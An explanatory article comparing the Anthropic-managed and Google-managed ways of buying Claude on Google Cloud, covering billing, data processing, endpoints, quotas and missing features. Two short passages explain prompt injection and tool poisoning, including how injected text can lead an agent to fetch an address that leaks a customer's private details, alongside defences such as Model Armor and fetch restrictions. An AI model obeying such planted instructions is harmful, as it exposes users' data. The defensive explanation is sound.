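# Anthropic-managed Claude on Google Cloud

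## What Google Cloud and Anthropic announced in October 2026

The American company Anthropic makes a family of AI models called Claude. A business that wants to build Claude into its own software can buy access from Anthropic or through a cloud provider such as Google Cloud, the part of Google that rents out computing power and software. In October 2026 the two companies launched another option, in which Anthropic runs the service and handles the customer's data, while the customer signs in with Google Cloud credentials and pays Google. It is called Claude Models on Google Cloud (Anthropic managed), or the Anthropic-managed offering for short.

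In *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud*, Michael Gerstenhaber (2026) announced for Google that Anthropic-managed Claude on Google Cloud had reached general availability, the stage at which a cloud product is open to all customers as a finished service. Gerstenhaber is vice president of product management for Gemini, Google's own family of models and a competitor of Claude. Google presented the offering as an addition to the existing option, in which Google itself runs Claude.

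The older option dates from March 2024, when Anthropic's *Claude 3 models on Vertex AI* (2024) announced the general availability of Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet on Vertex AI, Google Cloud's service for building and running AI applications. Google now calls that service Agent Platform, and it still includes the older option under the name Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed). Google Cloud advertises "two distinct ways to build with Claude models", and there is little sign that it plans to retire the one it runs. Recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 are available there, and Anthropic's documentation, *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, includes instructions for moving from the new offering to the older one. Customers who are content with the Google-managed offering can leave their code alone, but switching would require changing it because each offering has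 its own client software.

Anthropic-run Claude became generally available on Google Cloud in the same week that Google and OpenAI announced a more limited launch. On 21 October, they said that OpenAI's models, including GPT-6 Astra, were coming to Google Cloud as a private preview for selected business customers, according to Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026). Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026), a trade site's comparison of the two launches, found no published prices for the OpenAI models and a form for requesting access. Any Google Cloud customer could subscribe to Anthropic-run Claude through Google's online marketplace. Both launches fit a wider pattern in which cloud providers have become the main sales channel for the leading AI companies, according to CNA's *OpenAI to sell its top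 models on Google Cloud*. OpenAI was late to sell through multiple cloud providers because its exclusive distribution arrangement with Microsoft ran until April 2026.

Google and Anthropic probably both announced the Claude launch on 22 October, US time. Google's post is dated 23 October, while Digital Matters dates Anthropic's own article to 22 October, and the likeliest explanation is a time zone difference. The publication record of Google's post puts its first appearance at 00:10 on 23 October, without a time zone. If that is Universal Time, the post went up at 5:10 p.m. on 22 October in California, where both companies have their headquarters. A machine-written summary on a Chinese financial site, 金融界's *谷歌云开放Anthropic托管Claude部署选项* (2026), is stamped 09:26 on 23 October, presumably Beijing time, which would be 76 minutes later. The record of Google's post also contains a second time,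 just after midnight on the US East Coast, but if the Chinese time stamp is right, the post must have gone up earlier, because the summary appeared two and a half hours before that second time.

### What the customer is buying

A cloud provider owns or leases data centres and rents out the computing resources in them. Customers pay for the processors, storage and databases they use, and for finished software services that run on top, instead of buying their own machines. Large organisations often keep many of their systems with one provider, so the permissions, logs and invoices for those systems are already in one place. A new service that fits into that setup is easier to approve than one that needs a new supplier.

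Access to AI models is one of the services on sale. Customers use the models through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests from one program to another. The customer's program sends text, called a prompt, to an internet address and receives the model's answer in return. For example, a retailer's website might send a shopper's question about a late parcel and receive a draft reply. The retailer never holds a copy of the model. Google Cloud describes its version as "serverless", meaning the customer has no infrastructure to set up. Customers pay either for each use or a fixed fee for reserved capacity. Anthropic's own interface, the Claude API, offers the model along with related tools, such as those for executing code or storing files.

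Inference means running a trained model to produce an answer. Anthropic trains a model before releasing it, but inference happens for every request and uses expensive chips. Somebody has to keep enough chips ready, spread requests among them and reroute traffic when some fail. Google Cloud lists all of this among the jobs it does for customers when it runs Claude.

Google Cloud also has to check who is sending each request. It does this through identity and access management (IAM), which controls what each person or program may do. An administrator gives a role to an identity, such as an employee or the program behind the retailer's website, and the role carries permissions. On the Google-managed offering, a program can call Claude only if its identity has a role that includes permission to use the platform's models. If the administrator removes the role, access stops. IAM also controls access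 to the customer's databases and storage, so security staff have one set of rules to manage. AI companies that sell directly have more often relied on API keys, long secret strings that work for whoever has them. The Anthropic-managed offering uses Google Cloud credentials instead.

"Data processor" is a term from data-protection law, best known from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. A controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. The retailer is the controller of its shoppers' questions. Whichever company receives those questions and runs them through Claude is a processor, and the retailer needs a contract with it that governs how it handles them. A change of processor can therefore lead the retailer's lawyers to review the purchase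 again, even when the model and the invoice look the same.

A spending commitment is a customer's contract to spend a minimum sum with a cloud provider over a set period, usually for a discount. Suppose a company has promised to spend $10 million with Google Cloud over three years and has $3 million left to spend. Buying $1 million of Claude through Google reduces the remainder to $2 million, while buying the same amount directly from Anthropic leaves it at $3 million. The industry term for this reduction is "retiring" commitment, and Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*, the product page for both offerings, says that purchases of the Anthropic-managed one do this.

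### Four roles in one purchase

A developer who buys Claude directly from Anthropic, at the API rates in Anthropic's *Plans & pricing*, relies on Anthropic to make the model, run it, process the data and send the bill. The two Google Cloud offerings divide these tasks between Anthropic and Google in different ways.

| Role | Bought directly from Anthropic | Anthropic-managed offering | Google-managed offering |
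|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the model | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Runs the service | Anthropic | Anthropic, with inference on Google Cloud | Google |
| Processes the data | Anthropic | Anthropic | Google |
| Sends the bill | Anthropic | Google | Google |

Most of the entries for the two Google Cloud offerings come from the companies' own descriptions. Anthropic says Google Cloud is the data processor for the Google-managed offering, and that its own new offering runs inference on Google Cloud and bills customers through a single Google invoice. The evidence that Anthropic is the processor for the new offering is a little less direct. Digital Matters reported it from Anthropic's launch material, and 金融界 gave the same division in its summary of Google's post. It is also what one would expect if Anthropic runs the service.

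The company that runs a service may not own the computers it uses. Anthropic uses Amazon's data centres and chips to train and run Claude, and Google's custom chips as well, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. A customer who buys directly from Anthropic may therefore get an answer from a computer that Amazon owns. The company that runs the service decides how it works, including which features it has, how many requests a customer may send per minute, and when an old model is retired. Google makes those decisions for the Google-managed offering, and its model retirement dates can differ from those Anthropic sets for the Claude API.

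In Google's announcement, Gerstenhaber calls the Google-managed offering "in-boundary", although inference takes place on Google Cloud under both offerings. The boundary presumably refers to who controls the prompts and under what contract, rather than where they are processed. Under the Google-managed offering, Google remains responsible for the customer's prompts, and the customer has already vetted Google as a supplier. Anthropic takes on that responsibility under the Anthropic-managed offering, even if the prompts are processed in a Google data centre.

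In every column of the table, the company that runs the service also processes the data. These two roles are hard to separate, because a model cannot answer a prompt that its operator's systems never receive. Making the model is easier to separate from them. When Google first put Claude 3 on Vertex AI, Google Cloud promised not to share customers' data with the companies whose models it served. Billing is easier still to separate, because the cloud provider needs to know how much the customer used but doesn't need to see what the customer wrote. The provider charges the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, as Hindustan Times reported from the filing for Anthropic's stock-market listing.

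Until October, most Google Cloud customers could either have Google run Claude and bill them for it, or have Anthropic run it and take on a separate account and invoice. The new offering lets them have Anthropic run Claude while Google handles the billing. Anthropic quotes one customer, a firm that builds AI assistants for large companies, which wanted new Claude features on the day of their release. The firm called the decision easy because it could use its existing IAM set-up and count the usage towards its Google commitment. Anthropic chose the testimonial, but the firm's reasons are consistent with the table.

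### The names

Both offerings have changed names, so older material can mislead. Anthropic's documentation for the Google-run service was formerly titled *Claude on Vertex AI*. Anthropic later replaced "Vertex AI" with "Agent Platform" in the text, and the current title includes "Google managed" in brackets. Anthropic's product page for both offerings is headed "Claude on Google Cloud", so readers can't tell from that name alone which one is meant.

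The renaming also appears in a customer testimonial. On Google Cloud's page, a Shopify director praises the combination of "Claude and Vertex AI" in the company's shopping assistant. Anthropic's page has a nearly identical quote, with "Claude and Google Cloud" in place of "Claude and Vertex AI".

Before its launch, the new offering was called "Claude Platform on Google Cloud". That name appears in the description of a software package Anthropic published for programmers who wanted to connect to the service, which Socket's *@anthropic-ai/google-cloud-sdk* reproduces in a version from 17 July 2026. Anthropic described the service there as the first-party Claude API served through Google Cloud, "first-party" meaning Anthropic's own interface rather than Google's version of it. The package was public about three months before the launch, but few people were using it. It was only at version 0.0.6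 and had 539 downloads a week. By October, the service's name had "Models" in place of "Platform" and included the words "Anthropic managed". The new name makes the two products sound more alike, but it includes the main difference between them.

Program code is a more reliable guide to which service is in use than any of these titles. Software written with Anthropic's tools calls the Google-managed offering through a client named AnthropicVertex, after the old name of Google's platform, and the Anthropic-managed offering through one named AnthropicGoogleCloud. A team that inherits a program can search for these names to find out which service it is paying for.

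Cloud companies call a service "managed" when the customer does not have to operate it, and Google describes its own Claude offering as "fully managed" in that sense. Claude Managed Agents, the subject of Help Net Security's *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (2026), is a different product. Companies use it to build and run agents, which are programs in which Claude works through a task with tools, often with nobody watching each step.

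## Claude run by Google

Google's service opened in March 2024 with two of the Claude 3 models, more than two and a half years before Anthropic's. At the time, Anthropic promised that Claude 3 Opus, then its most capable model, would follow within weeks. The service was marketed as a way for customers to keep their data in the cloud environment they already used and manage access to Claude more easily.

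Google kept adding models as Anthropic released them. *Announcing Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (Bardoliwalla, 2024) announced the new Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and Haiku followed on 4 November. On 22 April 2026 Google made Vertex AI part of Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (Agent Platform) and renamed dozens of features, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google then added nine Claude models between 28 May and 9 November. The ninth, Claude Fable 5.2, came 18 days after the Anthropic-managed offering launched. On the same day Google introduced a fast mode for Claude, which produces output faster.

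### How a request reaches the model

A customer must enable Claude before a program can send it prompts. The customer needs a Google Cloud project, which is a container for a set of resources and their costs, with billing and Agent Platform enabled. An employee then opens the model's page in Model Garden, Google's catalogue of AI models, enables the model and accepts the terms. The employee needs the IAM role Consumer Procurement Entitlement Manager to do this. Sending prompts requires a separate permission, `aiplatform.endpoints.predict`, which comes with the Agent Platform User role. A company can therefore let a program use Claude without letting it sign up for new models.

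Anthropic keeps some control over who can buy Claude. It bars certain resellers from selling its products, and a customer can't enable Claude if one of them manages their Google billing account, according to Google Cloud's *Request predictions with Claude models*.

Suppose the retailer from the earlier example has done all this, and a shopper asks about a late parcel. The program behind the website uses the AnthropicVertex client. The programmer has given the client two settings, the project's ID and a location such as "global". The client obtains a temporary access token using the program's Google Cloud credentials and attaches it to the request. It then builds the address. After the name of Google's server, the address reads:

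`/v1/projects/PROJECT_ID/locations/global/publishers/anthropic/models/claude-opus-5-5:rawPredict`

From left to right, the parts of the address are the customer's project, the location, the publisher (the company that made the model), the model and the operation. "Predict" is Google's general word for inference. An address ending in `:rawPredict` returns the whole answer at once, and one ending in `:streamRawPredict` returns it piece by piece as the model writes. Google uses the same pattern for other partners' models, with a different publisher's name.

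The body of the request holds the shopper's question and a maximum length for the answer, in nearly the same format as on the Claude API. Anthropic describes two main differences: on Google's service, the model is named in the address instead of the body, and the version of the format is given in a body field called `anthropic_version` instead of a header (a line of information sent alongside the body). The field's usual value is `vertex-2023-10-16`, which also keeps the old name. The client makes both changes automatically, so only programmers who write requests by hand need to know about them.

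Google checks that the program's identity has the required permission, counts the request against the project's limits and sends it to a data centre where Claude is running. The answer comes back in Anthropic's format. In Google's sample code, the answer's identifier begins with `msg_vrtx_`, a quick way to tell which service produced a saved answer.

Because the formats are close, a team moving from the Anthropic-managed offering can keep most of its program unchanged after replacing the client. It has to check for features that Google's service lacks and change the names of models older than version 4.6, where Google puts an @ sign before the date. Google also caps each request at 30 MB. Plain text is unlikely to reach that, since recent models accept at most a million tokens (fragments of text), or about 3.5 MB by Google's estimate of three and a half characters per token. Scanned documents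 and images can reach the cap much sooner.

### Quotas and retirement dates

Google limits how many requests and tokens each customer can send per minute. For older models, it sets separate limits for each model. In its us-east5 region in Ohio, the default for Claude 3 Haiku is 245 requests and 600,000 tokens a minute, while the default for the much larger Claude 3 Opus is 20 requests and 105,000 tokens.

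Models launched after 26 May 2026 share quotas within a family, according to Google Cloud's *Quotas for Anthropic Claude models*. All new versions of Opus draw on one quota, for example, and all new versions of Sonnet on another. A customer can try a new Opus on the day it appears without applying for more quota, but the trial draws on the same quota as the customer's live traffic on the previous version.

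A customer's quota can also be zero. In the Google developer forum post *Anthropic Claude quotas stuck at 0*, a customer reported that Google's system had refused an increase for lack of usage history. In *Anthropic Claude quota stuck at "0 to 0" on new paid account*, another customer could not send a request despite having a verified payment method, enabling the models and accepting Anthropic's terms. Google warns that quotas vary by account and that it sometimes restricts access. Two forum posts can't show how common this is, but a new customer would be wise to check its quota before building anything.

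Google publishes the earliest date on which it might retire each model, and newer models sometimes have earlier dates than older ones. In September 2026, Google Cloud promised to keep Claude Opus 4.8 until at least 28 May 2027, a year after its release, but the newer Opus 5 only until 24 January 2027, six months after its release. Fable 5.1 also had an earlier date than Fable 5. Google may well keep the newer models longer than it has promised, but a customer who dislikes migrations has some reason to prefer the older ones.

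Google and Anthropic sometimes list different statuses for the same model. Google Cloud marks Claude Opus 4.5 as deprecated, which means it still works but will be retired. In November, Anthropic had not marked it as deprecated in its list of models on Google's service, although it had marked Sonnet 4.5 and several others. Google's dates apply here because Google will switch the model off.

### Three types of endpoint

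An endpoint is the internet address a program sends its requests to. Google offers three types for Claude, and the choice affects where the model runs, what it costs and which versions are available.

| Endpoint | Where Google sends the request | Price | Claude versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | Any region with spare capacity | Standard | Nearly all |
| Multi-region | Any region in the United States, or any in the European Union | 10 percent more | 4.7 and later |
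| Regional | One region that the customer names | 10 percent more | 4.6 and earlier |

At first, customers had to name a region. If that region was short of chips, their requests failed, even when chips were idle elsewhere. The global endpoint removes this problem by sending each request wherever there is room. *The global endpoint offers improved availability for Anthropic’s Claude on Vertex AI* (Yao and Pareek, 2025) announced its general availability in July 2025. *Claude at scale on Google Cloud* (Larbi and Nardini, 2026) gives the example of traffic moving from Iowa to Belgium when Iowa is full. However, answers may take longer, and Google doesn't promise to process the data in a particular country. An administrator who needs such a promise can set a policy that blocks the global endpoint for the whole organisation.

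Multi-region endpoints let Google move requests between data centres, but only within a chosen territory. *Multi-region endpoints are available for Claude on Vertex AI* (Lyall and Li, 2026) introduced them as a preview on 15 April 2026 and recommended them as the default for live services whose data has to stay in the United States or the European Union.

The global and multi-region endpoints both take account of prompt caching, in which the service stores its work on the start of a prompt for reuse. If the retailer starts every request with the same ten pages of returns policy, Google tries to send each request to a region that has already processed those pages, but uses another region if that one is busy.

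With the 10 percent surcharge, a customer who would pay $50,000 a month on the global endpoint pays $55,000 for the same usage on either of the others. Google was less clear about this at first. Yao and Pareek's announcement stated in one place that the global endpoint was cheaper than the regional ones and in another that the price was the same. Anthropic's documentation now gives the 10 percent figure.

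Regional endpoints on Google Cloud may not keep processing in a single region. Anthropic says they send requests only to the named region, and recommends them to customers who need their data to stay in one region. Google Cloud promises only that processing will stay within the wider country or territory, so a request sent to an Iowa endpoint will stay in the United States but may be processed outside Iowa. For Claude Opus 4.6, Google Cloud offers an endpoint in Ohio but lists the processing location as the US multi-region. A customer whose rules require processing in one location should get that commitment in writing from Google.

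### Which endpoints serve the newest models

According to Anthropic, regional endpoints serve only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. The quota table in Google's current documentation matches this. It lists Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in Ohio, Belgium and Singapore as well as on the global endpoint, but lists every model from Opus 4.7 onwards only on the global and multi-region endpoints.

Google seems to have settled on this division after April. In their announcement, Lyall and Li still listed Opus 4.7 on regional endpoints, though only in "select regions and consumption modes", and promised that several older models would soon reach the multi-region ones. The current table shows neither Opus 4.7 on regional endpoints nor those older models on multi-region ones.

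A customer who wants the newest Claude models therefore has three choices of location: anywhere, the United States or the European Union. These are adequate for a German company that only needs its data to stay in the EU, but not for a company that has to keep its data in Singapore. That company can use Opus 4.6 there, but Google has promised to keep the model only until 5 February 2027, and the newer models have no Singapore endpoint. Singapore is among the places where Google Cloud processes requests for Opus 5, but customers cannot select it.

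### Reserved capacity

Customers who pay per use compete for chips at busy times. A customer who can't risk delays can instead reserve capacity, which Google calls provisioned throughput. Google serves that customer's requests ahead of ordinary ones, up to the amount it has bought.

Google sells this capacity in "generative AI scale units". In January 2026, Google Cloud's *Supported models* listed one unit of Claude Opus 4.5 as 210 tokens per second, with a minimum order of 35 units, or 7,350 tokens per second. Each token the model writes counts as five input tokens, and each token it reads from a cache counts as a tenth of an input token.

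Suppose each of the retailer's requests has 2,000 tokens of input and 400 of output. Each request then uses 2,000 + (5 × 400) = 4,000 tokens of capacity, so the smallest order covers about 1.8 requests per second. If 1,800 of the input tokens come from a cache, each request uses 2,380 tokens of capacity and the same order covers about 3.1 requests per second. The minimum is high for a small business. Google has generally sold reserved Claude capacity through its sales staff, although it has also offered a private preview in which selected customers could manage the capacity themselves.

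Customers may be unable to reserve capacity for the newest models. Anthropic's documentation states that provisioned throughput needs a regional endpoint. Regional endpoints are available only for models up to version 4.6, so this requirement would rule out reserved capacity for every later model.

Google's documentation, however, suggests that Provisioned Throughput reservations are not limited to single regions. Its page for Opus 5 lists only global and multi-region endpoints, under a note that reads "Includes fixed quota & Provisioned Throughput". The same is true for Opus 4.8. Google also states in its general guidance on data location that one reservation can cover a whole territory, such as the United States.

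Anthropic's statement is probably out of date, because it matches the rule that Yao and Pareek gave in July 2025, when reserved capacity for Claude was available only on regional endpoints. Google's note isn't conclusive either, because it looks like standard wording. The same note appears on the page for Opus 4.6, above a list that includes the global endpoint, but in January Google's list of models with reserved capacity on that endpoint included none from Anthropic. The general guidance isn't specific to Claude. A customer who wants to reserve capacity for a new model should plan on a multi-region endpoint and have Google confirm the order before relying on it. If Google can't confirm it, the customer will have to choose between an older model with reserved capacity and a newer one without it.

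Larbi and Nardini describe batch prediction, an option for work that isn't urgent. A customer submits a large job, such as sorting a million documents, and Google runs it at low priority for a reduced price.

### Links to other Google services

Some customers choose the Google-managed offering because it works with other Google Cloud services. For example, customers can call Claude from inside BigQuery, Google's data warehouse (a database for analysing very large tables), to generate, summarise or translate text through a feature called BigQuery ML. An analyst at the retailer could have Claude summarise each of 200,000 product reviews with a database query, without writing a program to export the reviews and collect the results.

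Model Armor is a filter that checks prompts and answers against an organisation's content rules and looks for attacks on the model. Google Cloud promotes it to Claude customers as a defence against prompt injection and tool poisoning. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or an email. In tool poisoning, the attacker tampers with a tool that the model uses, for instance by planting instructions in its description. Since June 2026 customers have been able to apply Model Armor to everything that passes through Agent Gateway, the component of Agent Platform that controls traffic between agents, their tools and their users, but they have to turn it on themselves. Alongside Model Armor, Google recommends Security Command Center, which looks for threats across a customer's cloud systems and ranks them by importance.

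Customers can build agents with Google's Agent Development Kit, a set of code libraries, and run them on Agent Runtime. Larbi and Nardini suggest using Claude as the planner that breaks a job into steps and hands some of them to other agents. Those agents can come from other companies if they support Agent2Agent, a shared protocol for passing tasks between agents. VPC Service Controls let customers draw a boundary around their Agent Platform resources to stop data from leaking out.

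Some of these services don't depend on Google running the model. Google's semantic governance policies, a preview feature, check an agent's proposed actions against rules written in plain English. In October 2026 Google extended them to models from other providers, including Claude on Agent Platform and models accessed through Anthropic's or OpenAI's own interface. A company that buys Claude directly from Anthropic can apply the same rules to its agents, as long as their traffic goes through Agent Gateway and they don't stream their answers.

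## Claude run by Anthropic and reached through Google Cloud

Anthropic launched the Anthropic-managed offering on 22 October 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). After Google lets a request through, Anthropic handles everything else, so customers have to manage settings at both companies. Customers of the Google-managed offering deal almost entirely with Google.

### Setting up an account

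A customer starts by subscribing to the Anthropic-managed offering on Google Cloud Marketplace, an online shop where Google's customers buy software and services from other companies. Not every employee can do this. Google Cloud's *Access control with IAM* recommends the Billing Account Administrator role for people who buy any marketplace product. The role gives wide control over a company's Google spending, so a large company may give it to only a few finance staff, and a developer who wants to try the service may have to ask one of them to subscribe.

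The customer also needs an Anthropic account, because Anthropic's software keeps its own records of who is using it. Anthropic calls the top-level account an organisation and divides it into workspaces, which keep one group's use of Claude separate from another's, roughly as projects do at Google. The retailer from the earlier examples might have one workspace for its website and another for its analysts. Each workspace has an identifier beginning with `wrkspc_`, and the software that Anthropic published for the service in July 2026 normally can't send a request without one.

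The third requirement is permission for the program itself. On the Google-managed offering, the Agent Platform User role is enough. That role may not cover the Anthropic-managed offering, because the role's permission applies to Agent Platform's endpoints and Anthropic's service isn't part of Agent Platform. Programs that already call Claude through Google will probably need a new role to call it through Anthropic.

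In its instructions for using Claude Code, its programming agent, with the Google-managed offering, Anthropic tells customers to request access to each model in Model Garden and warns that approval may take 24 to 48 hours. A subscription to the Claude API as a whole should make those requests unnecessary, since Model Garden is the catalogue for Google's own platform. The subscription won't give every customer access to every model, because Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2, a restricted version of Fable 5.2, only to organisations that have passed one of its verification programmes.

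### How a request reaches Anthropic

The TypeScript package that Anthropic published in July shows how its client sends a request, although Anthropic may have changed some details since. The client is called AnthropicGoogleCloud, as it is in Anthropic's November instructions for Python.

Suppose the shopper asks about a late parcel again, but the retailer's website now uses the Anthropic-managed offering. The program creates a client, which needs the project, location and workspace to work out where to send the request. The location defaults to "global", and the workspace has no default. If the programmer leaves out the project, the client looks for it in the program's Google credentials.

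A programmer can write these settings into the code or store them as environment variables, which a program reads when it starts. This is probably why Anthropic's Python example creates the client with nothing in the brackets. The address doesn't depend on the model, so the model's name presumably goes in the body of the request, as it does when using the Claude API directly.

The client then has to prove who is calling, and it does so with a Google access token. According to the package description on Socket, it looks for one in three places:

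1. a function supplied by the programmer, which the client calls afresh for every request;
2. a Google login object that the programmer has passed to the client, for example to let the program act under a different identity;
3. Application Default Credentials, Google's standard method for finding whatever credentials are available on the machine.

Most programs can rely on the third, in which case the client fetches and renews tokens automatically. The client ignores Anthropic API keys, even if one is stored on the same machine. If it used an old key left on the laptop of a developer who once bought Claude directly from Anthropic, it would send the company's prompts through the wrong account and bill them to it.

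Some companies route all their AI traffic through a gateway, a server of their own that keeps logs and adds the credentials. The client has a setting for this setup that omits the token and sends the request to the gateway's address.

After a request passes Google's access check, Anthropic's service runs it through the model on Google Cloud's hardware and returns the answer in Claude API format. The program can receive the answer whole or piece by piece, as on the Google-managed offering.

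Anthropic's *Use WIF with Google Cloud* describes how direct customers can also avoid API keys, by using workload identity federation. A program running on Google Cloud obtains an identity token from Google and exchanges it for an Anthropic access token. The programmer has to supply identifiers for an Anthropic organisation and an Anthropic service account, which is an account for a program. Google's token lasts about an hour, and in most programming languages Anthropic's software repeats the exchange before it expires. The customer still has to manage the program's account at Anthropic, and Anthropic still sends the bill. The Anthropic-managed offering requires no exchange, and the customer can cut off a program by changing its role in Google's IAM. For a customer who has already set up federation, the main gains are control through IAM and billing through Google.

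### Who sets the rate limits

Google's quotas apply only to the Google-managed offering. Anthropic almost certainly sets the limits on the Anthropic-managed offering, because it runs the service and already sets limits for Claude API customers by usage tier (Start, Build and Scale).

A quota at Google is therefore unlikely to carry over. A company that has spent months getting Google to raise its limits should ask Anthropic what limits it will get before moving any live traffic. The separation could help a new customer. The two people who complained on Google's forum that their Claude quotas were stuck at zero could have tried the Anthropic-managed offering, if it had existed, without waiting for Google to raise their quotas.

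### What the Google-managed offering lacks

Anthropic publishes a list of features that the Google-managed offering doesn't support. Most have some substitute, though the work involved varies a great deal.

| Missing feature | What it does | Substitute on the Google-managed offering |
|---|---|---|
| Files API | Stores a file so that later requests can refer to it | Include the file in every request |
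| URL sources | Let a request point to an image or document on the web | Download it and send the contents |
| Code execution | Runs code that Claude writes, on the provider's servers | Run the code on the customer's own machines |
| Web fetch | Retrieves the contents of a web page or document | Have the customer's program retrieve it |
| Advisor | Lets the Claude model doing a task consult another Claude model | Send the second model a separate request |
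| Agent Skills | Give Claude packaged instructions and scripts for a type of task | Put the instructions in the prompt |
| MCP connector | Links Claude to outside tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard | Make the link in the customer's program |
| Programmatic tool calling | Lets Claude write code that calls several tools | Handle each tool call separately |
| Message Batches API | Accepts many requests at once for later processing | Google's batch prediction |
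| Models API | Reports what each model can do | Look it up in Google's documentation |
| Admin, Compliance, and Usage and Cost APIs | Let programs manage accounts, retrieve activity records and report spending | Google's IAM, logging and billing tools |
| Claude Managed Agents | Runs complete agents on the provider's servers | Build an agent and run it on Agent Runtime |
| Server-side fallback | Tries a backup model within the same request | Have the customer's program send a second request |

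The model is the same on both offerings, and a program that only sends questions and reads answers will work almost the same way on either. Most of the missing features depend on something outside the model, such as a store for files, a machine for running code or a database of accounts. Anthropic has built these around its own API, and Google would have to build or host its own versions. That probably explains the gaps better than Google wanting to restrict Claude.

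Tools are an example of this division. A language model can't open a web page or run a calculation itself. It writes a request for an action, and a program carries out the action and returns the result. If the customer's own program carries out the action, the tool also works on the Google-managed offering. The supported tools of this kind in Anthropic's June 2026 documentation include ones for editing text, giving commands to a computer and operating a screen.

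With a server-side tool, the provider's servers carry out the action and the customer's program waits for the answer. Web search is the main server-side tool on the Google-managed offering, and Google Cloud lists it among the reasons to use Claude there. The offering doesn't include web fetch, so Claude could search for a courier's page about delays in Leeds, but the retailer's program would have to retrieve the page if Claude needed to read all of it.

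A program that retrieves web pages is easy to write but harder to make safe. Through prompt injection, an attacker can get the model to fetch an address that contains a customer's private details, which sends those details to whoever owns the address. Since 7 October, Anthropic has limited web fetch in Claude Managed Agents to addresses that have already appeared in certain parts of the session, such as a user's message or a search result, so Claude can't fetch an address it has made up. A company that builds its own substitute has to design and maintain such defences itself.

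Claude Managed Agents is the largest item in the table. Without it, a developer has to write the loop that sends Claude a task, carries out the actions it requests, returns the results and decides when to stop. The developer also has to keep the agent running if a machine fails halfway through. Anthropic's service does both, and since 9 October its agents have been able to split up large jobs. An agent asked to review several hundred contracts can write a program that runs many other agents in phases and combines their findings. Google's Agent Development Kit and Agent Runtime provide many of the same functions, but a team that has built on Anthropic's version would have to rebuild its agents to use them.

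The other gaps matter less than the length of the list suggests. Google has its own batch service, and a company that already tracks its spending in Google's billing tools may not need Anthropic's. Anthropic moved the Usage and Cost API to legacy status on 29 October, so it still works but has a successor. Server-side fallback saves only a few lines of code, because a program can send the same question to a second model when the first doesn't answer.

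Google may not close the gaps soon. Every feature missing in June was still missing in November, and server-side fallback had joined the list of missing features. But such gaps can close. On 2 December Anthropic announced a public preview of Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's counterpart to Agent Platform.

### How complete the Anthropic-managed offering is

Anthropic promises "all Claude models and capabilities, at launch" on its product page, and the July package was meant to give access to Anthropic's whole API. Taken at face value, these statements cover every feature in the table, and the product page lists no exceptions.

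Anthropic's announcements of individual features are more precise, because they usually name the services where each feature works. Some omit the Anthropic-managed offering. On 9 November Anthropic launched a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2, which produces output up to two and a half times as quickly at twice the price ($80 instead of $40 per million output tokens). The announcement mentions only the Claude API. Anthropic might have meant the Claude API to include the version on Google Cloud, but it listed the two separately when it announced the model that day, so the fast mode was probably for direct customers only.

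When a conversation switches to Fable 5.2 from a different Claude model, Fable 5.2 can use the earlier model's reasoning. Anthropic says this works on the Claude API and the Google-managed offering, but doesn't mention the Anthropic-managed one. This omission is stranger than the previous one, because it would mean Google's version has a Claude API feature that Anthropic's own version lacks. It is as likely to be a mistake in the announcement as a real difference.

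The maximum size of a request is also uncertain. On 28 October Anthropic raised it from 32 MB to 128 MB on the "first-party Claude API", a phrase it had also used in July for the service on Google Cloud. If the new limit applies there, customers can send scanned documents more than four times as large as the Google-managed offering's 30 MB cap allows. If it doesn't, the two limits may be almost equal.

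Some administrative features may have no use in the Anthropic-managed offering. For example, Anthropic's Admin API can manage a company's API keys, but the offering's client doesn't accept API keys. A buyer who needs a particular feature should test it with a request before committing to more than a trial.

### New models and features on launch day

Claude Fable 5.2 is a useful test of Anthropic's promise because it came out on 9 November, less than three weeks after the Anthropic-managed offering. Both that offering and the Google-managed one had the model on the day of release.

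Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September and Haiku 5.5 on 7 October, and says each was available on the Google-managed offering the day it was released. So a customer who only wanted prompt access to new models would have gained nothing that autumn by switching to Anthropic's service.

Users of Claude Code on the Google-managed offering need to check which model they are getting. In late November, a user who typed "sonnet" without a version got Sonnet 4.5, although Sonnet 5.5 had been out for almost two months and Anthropic was about to retire 4.5 from its own API. Sonnet 5.5 was available, but a company had to choose it by name. Anthropic advises companies to specify a version anyway, so that they decide when their staff change models.

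New features are a better reason to switch. The Anthropic-managed offering had fast mode for Opus 5.5 from its first day, 22 October, a week after Anthropic opened fast mode to all direct customers. The Google-managed offering also supports fast mode on some models.

A clearer difference between the two offerings is message threads, which Anthropic released as a beta on 2 November. A program normally has to send the whole conversation with every request, because the model keeps no memory between requests. With message threads, the provider keeps the conversation on its servers and the program sends only what is new, which makes requests smaller and answers start sooner. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, so threads help an agent that works continuously more than a person who returns after a longer break. At launch, Anthropic made threads available on the Anthropic-managed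 offering and Microsoft's cloud, but not on the Google-managed offering.

Message threads are only one example, but they fit the longer list of missing features because they also need something besides the model, in this case a place to store conversations. Future features of that kind will likely arrive immediately on the service that Anthropic runs, and later or never on the one that Google runs. The fast mode for Fable 5.2 suggests that even Anthropic's service on Google Cloud will sometimes get features late.

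### Moving a program between the two

Moving a simple program takes a few minutes. Suppose the retailer has a small Python program that answers shoppers' questions with Claude Haiku 4.5 on the Anthropic-managed offering. It begins like this:

```python
from anthropic import AnthropicGoogleCloud

client = AnthropicGoogleCloud()
model = "claude-haiku-4-5-20251001"
```

To use the Google-managed offering, the programmer installs the version of Anthropic's package that includes the other client, called `anthropic[vertex]`, and changes the beginning to this:

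```python
from anthropic import AnthropicVertex

client = AnthropicVertex(project_id="my-shop", region="global")
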